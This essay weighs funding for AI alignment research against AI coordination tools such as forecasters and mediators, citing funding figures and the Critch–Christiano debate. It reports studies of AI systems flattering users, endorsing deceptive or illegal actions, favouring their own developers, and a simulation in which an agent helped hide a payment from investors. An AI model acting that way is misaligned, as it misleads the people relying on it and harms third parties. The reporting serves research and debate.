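How much alignment work speeds up AI therefore depends on the kind of work. Human feedback made products much more attractive, but the exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5 would have done little to help sell it, because they seemed at the time to make the model lazier. Safer models may also tempt companies to race faster, although in Gan's model the faster racing offsets at most about a third of the benefit.

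Some safety methods also improve companies' products. Critics dislike this side effect, but it means companies will adopt these methods without any agreement to do so.

### When the adviser flatters

Forecasters, mediators and facilitators built on language models inherit the models' faults. Suppose a chief executive who wants to release a new model asks an AI forecaster how likely it is to cause serious harm. If the forecaster leans towards what the executive hopes to hear, its answer will make the executive more confident without informing them, and they may make a worse decision than they would have made without it.

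*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three forms of sycophancy. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, echo the user's opinions, or protect the user's self-image by accepting a premise it should challenge.

Recent models do well on some measures of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports small tests in which several models almost never gave a sycophantic answer, though it takes this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. Anthropic's own audits score models from 1 to 10 for unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology, where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports average scores of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Claude Opus 5.

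The models do worse on broader measures. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to accept responsibility and repair a damaged relationship. This effect would be especially bad if the user were a negotiator.

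*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including the main chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave users more arguments for the choice they were already leaning towards than against it. The paper found no trend towards more sycophancy over time and no significant improvement.

These results are compatible. A model can stick to the right answer about a fact and avoid gushing praise while still giving people mostly the arguments they want to hear. That last behavior is probably the most harmful in a deliberation tool, because people deliberate partly to hear the other side. If two rival companies each used such an assistant to prepare for talks, both could arrive more certain of their own position.

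A model may also favour the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some companies' models play down controversies about their own developer, a bias detectable only by comparing many answers. The bias is not universal. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that mentioned an AI company and estimated how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same probability whether or not the post mentioned OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the post mentioned Google.

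Testing a rival's model for bias before accepting it as a mediator is alignment research, and so is removing any bias found. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the automated researchers made the least progress in reducing sycophancy and concealed uncertainty, two of the most damaging faults in an adviser.

Designers can avoid part of the problem in AI forecasting by withholding the user's opinion from the system, which then can't lean towards it. They can't do this with an AI mediator, because it has to work from what the parties think. AI mediation therefore seems to depend more heavily on alignment than AI forecasting does.

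### Whose goals, and which rivals

Alignment research can help make a system do what someone intends, but it can't settle whose intentions the system should serve. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an AI agent helped a company's founder hide a payment from investors. The agent served its user's goal well but harmed other people. Likewise, a government that wanted to dominate its neighbours would get more from an obedient system than from an unreliable one.

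Whose interests an AI system should serve is a political question, and deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are much better suited to answering it than a training method. Developers currently decide most of this themselves. Anthropic sets out what it wants in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, but Google has not published a comparable document for Gemini, according to Lynch and colleagues. The public exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI ran changed only a few passages of such documents.

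Researchers also can't make rival companies use the safer method. Publishing it helps, and Anthropic has released the software behind its automated researchers so that others can use it to align their own models. But a competitor may still decline a method that makes its product slower or more cautious, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic has since said that it won't accept that kind of compromise for more powerful models, but this promise will be harder to keep if customers prefer a less cautious rival.

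A rule requiring every developer's models to pass the same alignment test before release could remove the temptation. But Anthropic's tests did not reveal how serious the problem in Mythos 5 was, so alignment researchers would first have to design a better test.

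## Funding, expert judgement and the dispute over priorities

Technical alignment has far more money and people than coordination tools do, which is the main reason some people want to move resources towards the tools. The published figures are rough, and most cover AI safety as a whole rather than either field alone.

### Money and people

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of grantmakers, has the widest count of the funding. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. More than half in each year comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The totals include policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research. They count some money twice, because funders give to each other, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

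The table lists these totals alongside narrower programmes described by UK AISI, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* and the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*.

| Funding | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers in the bulletin, 2025 | about $550 million | AI safety of every kind |
| The same grantmakers, expected for 2026 | about $1.8 billion | AI safety of every kind |
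| Alignment Project, total by February 2026 | £27 million | Alignment research |
| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, 2025 | about $16 million | Forecasting by people and by AI |
| Coefficient Giving's call, closed February 2026 | $8–10 million planned | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning |
| Future of Life Foundation's fellowship, July to October 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per person | Pilot projects on AI for human reasoning |

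Even if the fellowship had paid a hundred people the top stipend, it would have cost $5 million. Together with the Forecasting Fund, that comes to about $21 million for 2025, or less than 4% of the AI safety total. The true share for coordination tools may be somewhat higher, since other funders make small grants in the area.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) funds research on keeping large numbers of interacting AI agents safe. It doesn't fund tools that help people cooperate, though it could easily be mistaken for a programme that does.

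Coefficient Giving's call covered forecasting and reasoning. The forecasting part covered systems that answer questions directly and tools that break a vague question, such as what a policy's overall effect will be, into smaller ones that forecasters can answer and score. The reasoning part covered fact-checkers and tests of whether a model can identify its own limits. Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of the projects to deal directly with global catastrophic risks.

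In late February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its transformative AI fund, so the closure does not necessarily reflect its judgement of the tools. Forecasting proposals now probably compete with alignment proposals for some of the same money. Choosing between them may be the closest anyone has come to comparing the value of the two, but the grantmaker does this internally and publishes no estimate.

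*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The count is based on a list of organisations, and a reader soon pointed out some that were missing. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. Nobody seems to have counted the people who build coordination tools, but Qureshi found "only a handful of projects" in September 2025. Headcounts are also a weaker measure of research effort than they were, because AI agents can now do some alignment research for a few dollars an hour.

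Both fields receive far less money than the AI industry. According to *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, global funding for AI safety is less than 1% of what investors put into frontier AI companies each year. The ratio is about 1 to 500 if data-centre construction is included.

### What experts have and haven't compared

No published survey appears to have asked researchers how they would divide a budget between alignment research and coordination tools. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and about 70% of those who answered wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. But the survey's definition of safety research included some policy research, so the result doesn't show which of the two they would favor.

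The only estimates of the right share are individual guesses. Forethought suggested about 30% for all useful AI applications and thought the share could later exceed half. One reader of its essay preferred closer to 5%, expecting politicians and businesses to pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, and thought automated safety research had fewer commercial buyers. Forethought replied that whichever company was winning the AI race would have an obvious interest in automated safety research too.

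No published cost-effectiveness estimate directly compares coordination tools with technical alignment work. The closest substitute is a dispute about what forecasting has achieved. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by someone who led the rankings on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, estimates that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The critic cites hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria as results of the movement's other spending, but no comparable result from forecasting. The critic also notes that most of the money went to platforms and software. If the forecasts were very useful, more funders would presumably be paying teams to answer important questions.

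The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars in such grants, answered in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. According to the reply, much of the institute's influence is confidential, including work that informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models. In one public example, forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. The chief executive also admits being underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI progress.

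The public example shows that a forecast can influence a grantmaker, and most of the government programmes could not show that kind of influence. It does not show whether the new benchmarks made AI safer. In the confidential cases, outsiders cannot verify the institute's claims that it had an effect and that the effect was good. One reader thought the effect might have been bad, since superforecasters tend to put the risk of extinction very low. The chief executive replied that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree.

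In its defence, the institute also argues that governments and philanthropists spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a very small fraction of that on better information seems reasonable. A researcher who works on a forecasting platform for social science suggested checking such claims by finding out how much of an organisation's budget forecasts inform and how much they improve that spending. If an organisation spends $1 billion and its forecasting costs $10 million, forecasts that inform every decision only have to make the money 1% more effective to pay for themselves, while forecasts that inform 1% of the spending have to double its effectiveness. The researcher thinks the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts will do nothing substantive with them.

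### The case for moving resources

Neglect matters because the first people in a field usually take the best opportunities. A common simplification is that each doubling of a field does the same amount of good, which makes the value of one more person inversely proportional to the field's size. Suppose 60 people (an invented figure) work on coordination tools and 600 on technical safety. If doubling each field did the same amount of good, one more person would do ten times as much good working on coordination tools. Technical safety would still be the better choice if doubling it were worth more than ten times as much as doubling the work on tools.

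The size of the smaller field depends on who is counted. Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, and several companies sell AI forecasting. AI systems matched the best human forecasters in 2026, largely through general progress and commercial effort, which supports the view that such tools would arrive anyway. Citizens' assemblies and treaty verification have no comparable market, so neglect is a much stronger argument for prioritizing them.

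Qureshi accepts that commercial demand lowers the value of charitable work but thinks having tools even a few months sooner could matter. The technology behind the mRNA vaccines existed by the mid-2000s, yet the vaccines arrived almost a year into the Covid pandemic. A verification tool that arrived just after rival governments had given up on a deal would be similarly late.

Advocates add that the tools help with many problems. Better negotiation could prevent wars and improve pandemic planning whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. This is an advantage over alignment research, although someone who cares mainly about extinction from AI will give it little weight.

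Two other arguments for coordination tools are weaker than they look. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* counts it as an advantage that people can build the tools without waiting for anyone's agreement. This is an advantage over campaigning for a pause, but not over alignment research, which doesn't need permission either. In both cases, the hard part is getting somebody with power to adopt the result. Supporters also say that coordination tools will improve automatically as AI does. Automated alignment research will too, at least on failures that have a good test.

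### Critch and Christiano on the next researcher

In 2021 two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, publicly debated what an additional researcher should work on. Christiano had helped invent training on human feedback. Critch had described a future in which companies hand more and more of their work to AI systems, each system serves its owner's competitive advantage, and humans gradually lose control of the economy.

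Christiano replied that good alignment would basically prevent that outcome. In Critch's story, people adopt badly aligned systems because those systems are more capable. Progress on alignment would reduce how much capability people give up by choosing safer systems, so they would choose them more often. Christiano thought cooperation was one of several ways to improve that choice, and that researchers should compare it with working on alignment directly. He judged that general improvements in cooperation or wisdom probably do less for alignment per unit of effort than alignment research does, but also help with many other problems.

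Critch thought people were "failing to cooperate on alignment" and that solving this required skill in both cooperation and alignment. He denied believing that cooperation was the whole problem, but he thought the next researcher would do more good working on it, because almost everyone worried about existential risk was working on alignment and almost no one on cooperation. He complained that whenever he said this, people heard him telling them to stop working on alignment. Christiano pointed out that Critch had earlier advised additional researchers against making alignment cheaper or easier, which sounds much like telling them not to work on it.

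Critch and Christiano's main factual disagreement was over what makes companies release AI systems. Critch thought a company deploys a system once it is reliable enough to serve the company's own interests, so better alignment could bring deployment forward without making the wider economy safe. Christiano thought companies continually trade alignment off against capability. They left the question open, partly because confidentiality agreements covered much of the evidence.

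Later events partly support both Critch and Christiano. Training on human feedback made chatbots good enough to sell, as Critch's account would predict. Anthropic released a less cautious version of Mythos 5 because staff found it more usable, which looks more like Christiano's trade-off. A method that was both safe and convenient would probably have changed that decision.

Despite their dispute, both thought that better cooperation also speeds up the arrival of new problems, and that making people's beliefs more accurate has fewer side effects. Critch tentatively added an exception for self-fulfilling beliefs. A person who learns accurately that others expect to cheat may cheat first, and ways of improving accuracy that encourage this could be worse than no improvement. A similar danger arises in the race models when a laboratory learns that its rival is close behind.

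Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the discussion, guessed that for any given person the choice between the two fields matters less than which one interests them more. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't help a foundation decide how to divide a billion dollars.

### Who benefits first, and who designs the process

Some of the most serious objections to coordination tools come from their supporters. One is that the best-equipped groups will gain first. Rich and poor people use much the same email and phones, but a tool that uses computing power to improve decisions gives the biggest advantage to whoever can buy the most computing power. Small groups will also find it easier to coordinate than whole societies, which adds to the risk of collusion.

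Qureshi replies that people with truly malicious aims are uncommon and that builders can work to spread access. The second point is stronger, because unequal access can do harm without malice. For example, an AI company could cause harm by using better forecasts simply to get ahead of its rivals. Cheap tools for parliaments, regulators and journalists would help reduce this imbalance, but they would need funding.

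Another objection is that no structure for deliberation is neutral. The choice between proportional representation and first-past-the-post can decide who governs, and whoever designs a discussion similarly influences what people notice and compare. The AI facilitators in the charity experiment moved money between causes without being instructed to. People also have good reason to distrust an argument that seems faultless but reaches a strange conclusion, because swindlers also make such arguments.

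A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models behind these tools not to be subtly biased. The reply was that developers could test models for bias and correct them as they went. The reader agreed that testing was important but expected half of the public to see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half to see it as right-wing. The reader therefore suggested building a separate model with fully published training data. Testing should reduce real bias, but it may not persuade people who distrust the testers. Polis and Community Notes have an advantage here because their scoring rules are simple enough for critics to check.

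Vague goals also make it easy for funders to back dozens of start-ups under a heading like "better collective reasoning" without asking which of them would change a dangerous decision. Funders can then avoid choosing between, say, a popular fact-checking app and slow work on treaty inspection. Global action on AI probably depends mostly on democratic oversight and international agreements, and the institutions responsible for these are designed to adopt new technology slowly. One response is to aim at smaller targets, such as individual legislators or executive branch officials. That could make adoption easier but would leave most people out.

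### When people want different things

Better information resolves misunderstandings, but people sometimes want incompatible things. A nationalist may rather see both countries destroyed than see a rival country win. A company may profit from a risk that falls mostly on others. A person with a dying parent may want powerful AI soon even if haste makes it more dangerous.

The last of these disagreements can arise without either side being mistaken, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose building powerful AI now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a ten-year delay would reduce that to 5%, and AI that goes well cures the diseases of old age. Without a delay, a young person and an older person each have an 80% chance of reaching the cures. With a delay, a young person who has a 99% chance of living another ten years has a 94% chance of reaching them (0.99 × 0.95), while an older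 person who has a 50% chance of living that long has a 48% chance. If both care only about their own survival, the young person will vote for the delay and the older person against it, even though they agree on every fact.

Supporters answer that most people are partisan out of fear and loyalty, which leaves room for bargains. The older person may also care about grandchildren, and governments could compensate people who lose from a delay, for example by funding research into the diseases that threaten them. A mediator could help find such terms. The design of the bargaining still affects who gets what. Some people, such as those who want their enemies dead more than they want anything for themselves, may not accept any terms.

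### The internet's record and the shortage of time

Some readers of Douglas's essay were sceptical for historical reasons. One wrote that in 1980 they would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions than today's chatbots, yet its effects had been mixed. Douglas agreed that language models would probably make some things better and others worse by default, but thought people were still far from using everything the internet had made possible.

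Another reader, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and blamed its decline on companies that began to optimise for engagement. If that is right, a coordination tool's business model may matter as much as its design. A developer that depends on user ratings, for example, has a reason to build an AI mediator that flatters both sides. A third reader feared that the tools would produce a few factions that were harmonious internally but hostile to one another.

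The time available may also be short. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the head of Elicit, a company that makes AI research software, describes a common expectation that perhaps 6 to 12 months will separate human-level AI from superintelligence. On that view, institutions need to be using the tools before that period begins, and the speaker suggested that helping with adoption might be the most important job. Less than a year after the talk, Amodei warned that AI had already begun to speed up its own development.

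A very fast transition would hurt both coordination tools and alignment research, but it would probably hurt alignment research less. One company can apply a new training method to its next model within weeks, but governments that have never used an AI mediator are unlikely to trust one with a treaty that quickly. Someone who expects such a transition therefore has a reason to favour alignment research, unless the tools can get an agreement in place beforehand.

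### Disagreements that evidence could settle, and others

Much of this dispute is about facts. People disagree about how soon the market would supply the tools without charitable money, whether decision-makers would use them, how much time remains, and whether better alignment brings deployment forward. AI companies could help answer the last question by publishing what delayed or hastened their past releases. Funders could test whether decision-makers would use the tools by offering a forecasting service to a randomly chosen half of the agencies that ask for one, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

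Other disagreements are about values, so more data would not end them. People differ over how much benefits outside AI should count, how to weigh people alive today against future generations, and how much concentrated power to accept. One critic of the broad, democratic version of the strategy would be content to improve the judgement of a few powerful people and hope that they are benevolent. A supporter of the tools replied that a brief period of near-dictatorship would be better than extinction, but that they would accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction to avoid such a period. These two could fund different work even if they agreed on how much risk each dollar removes.
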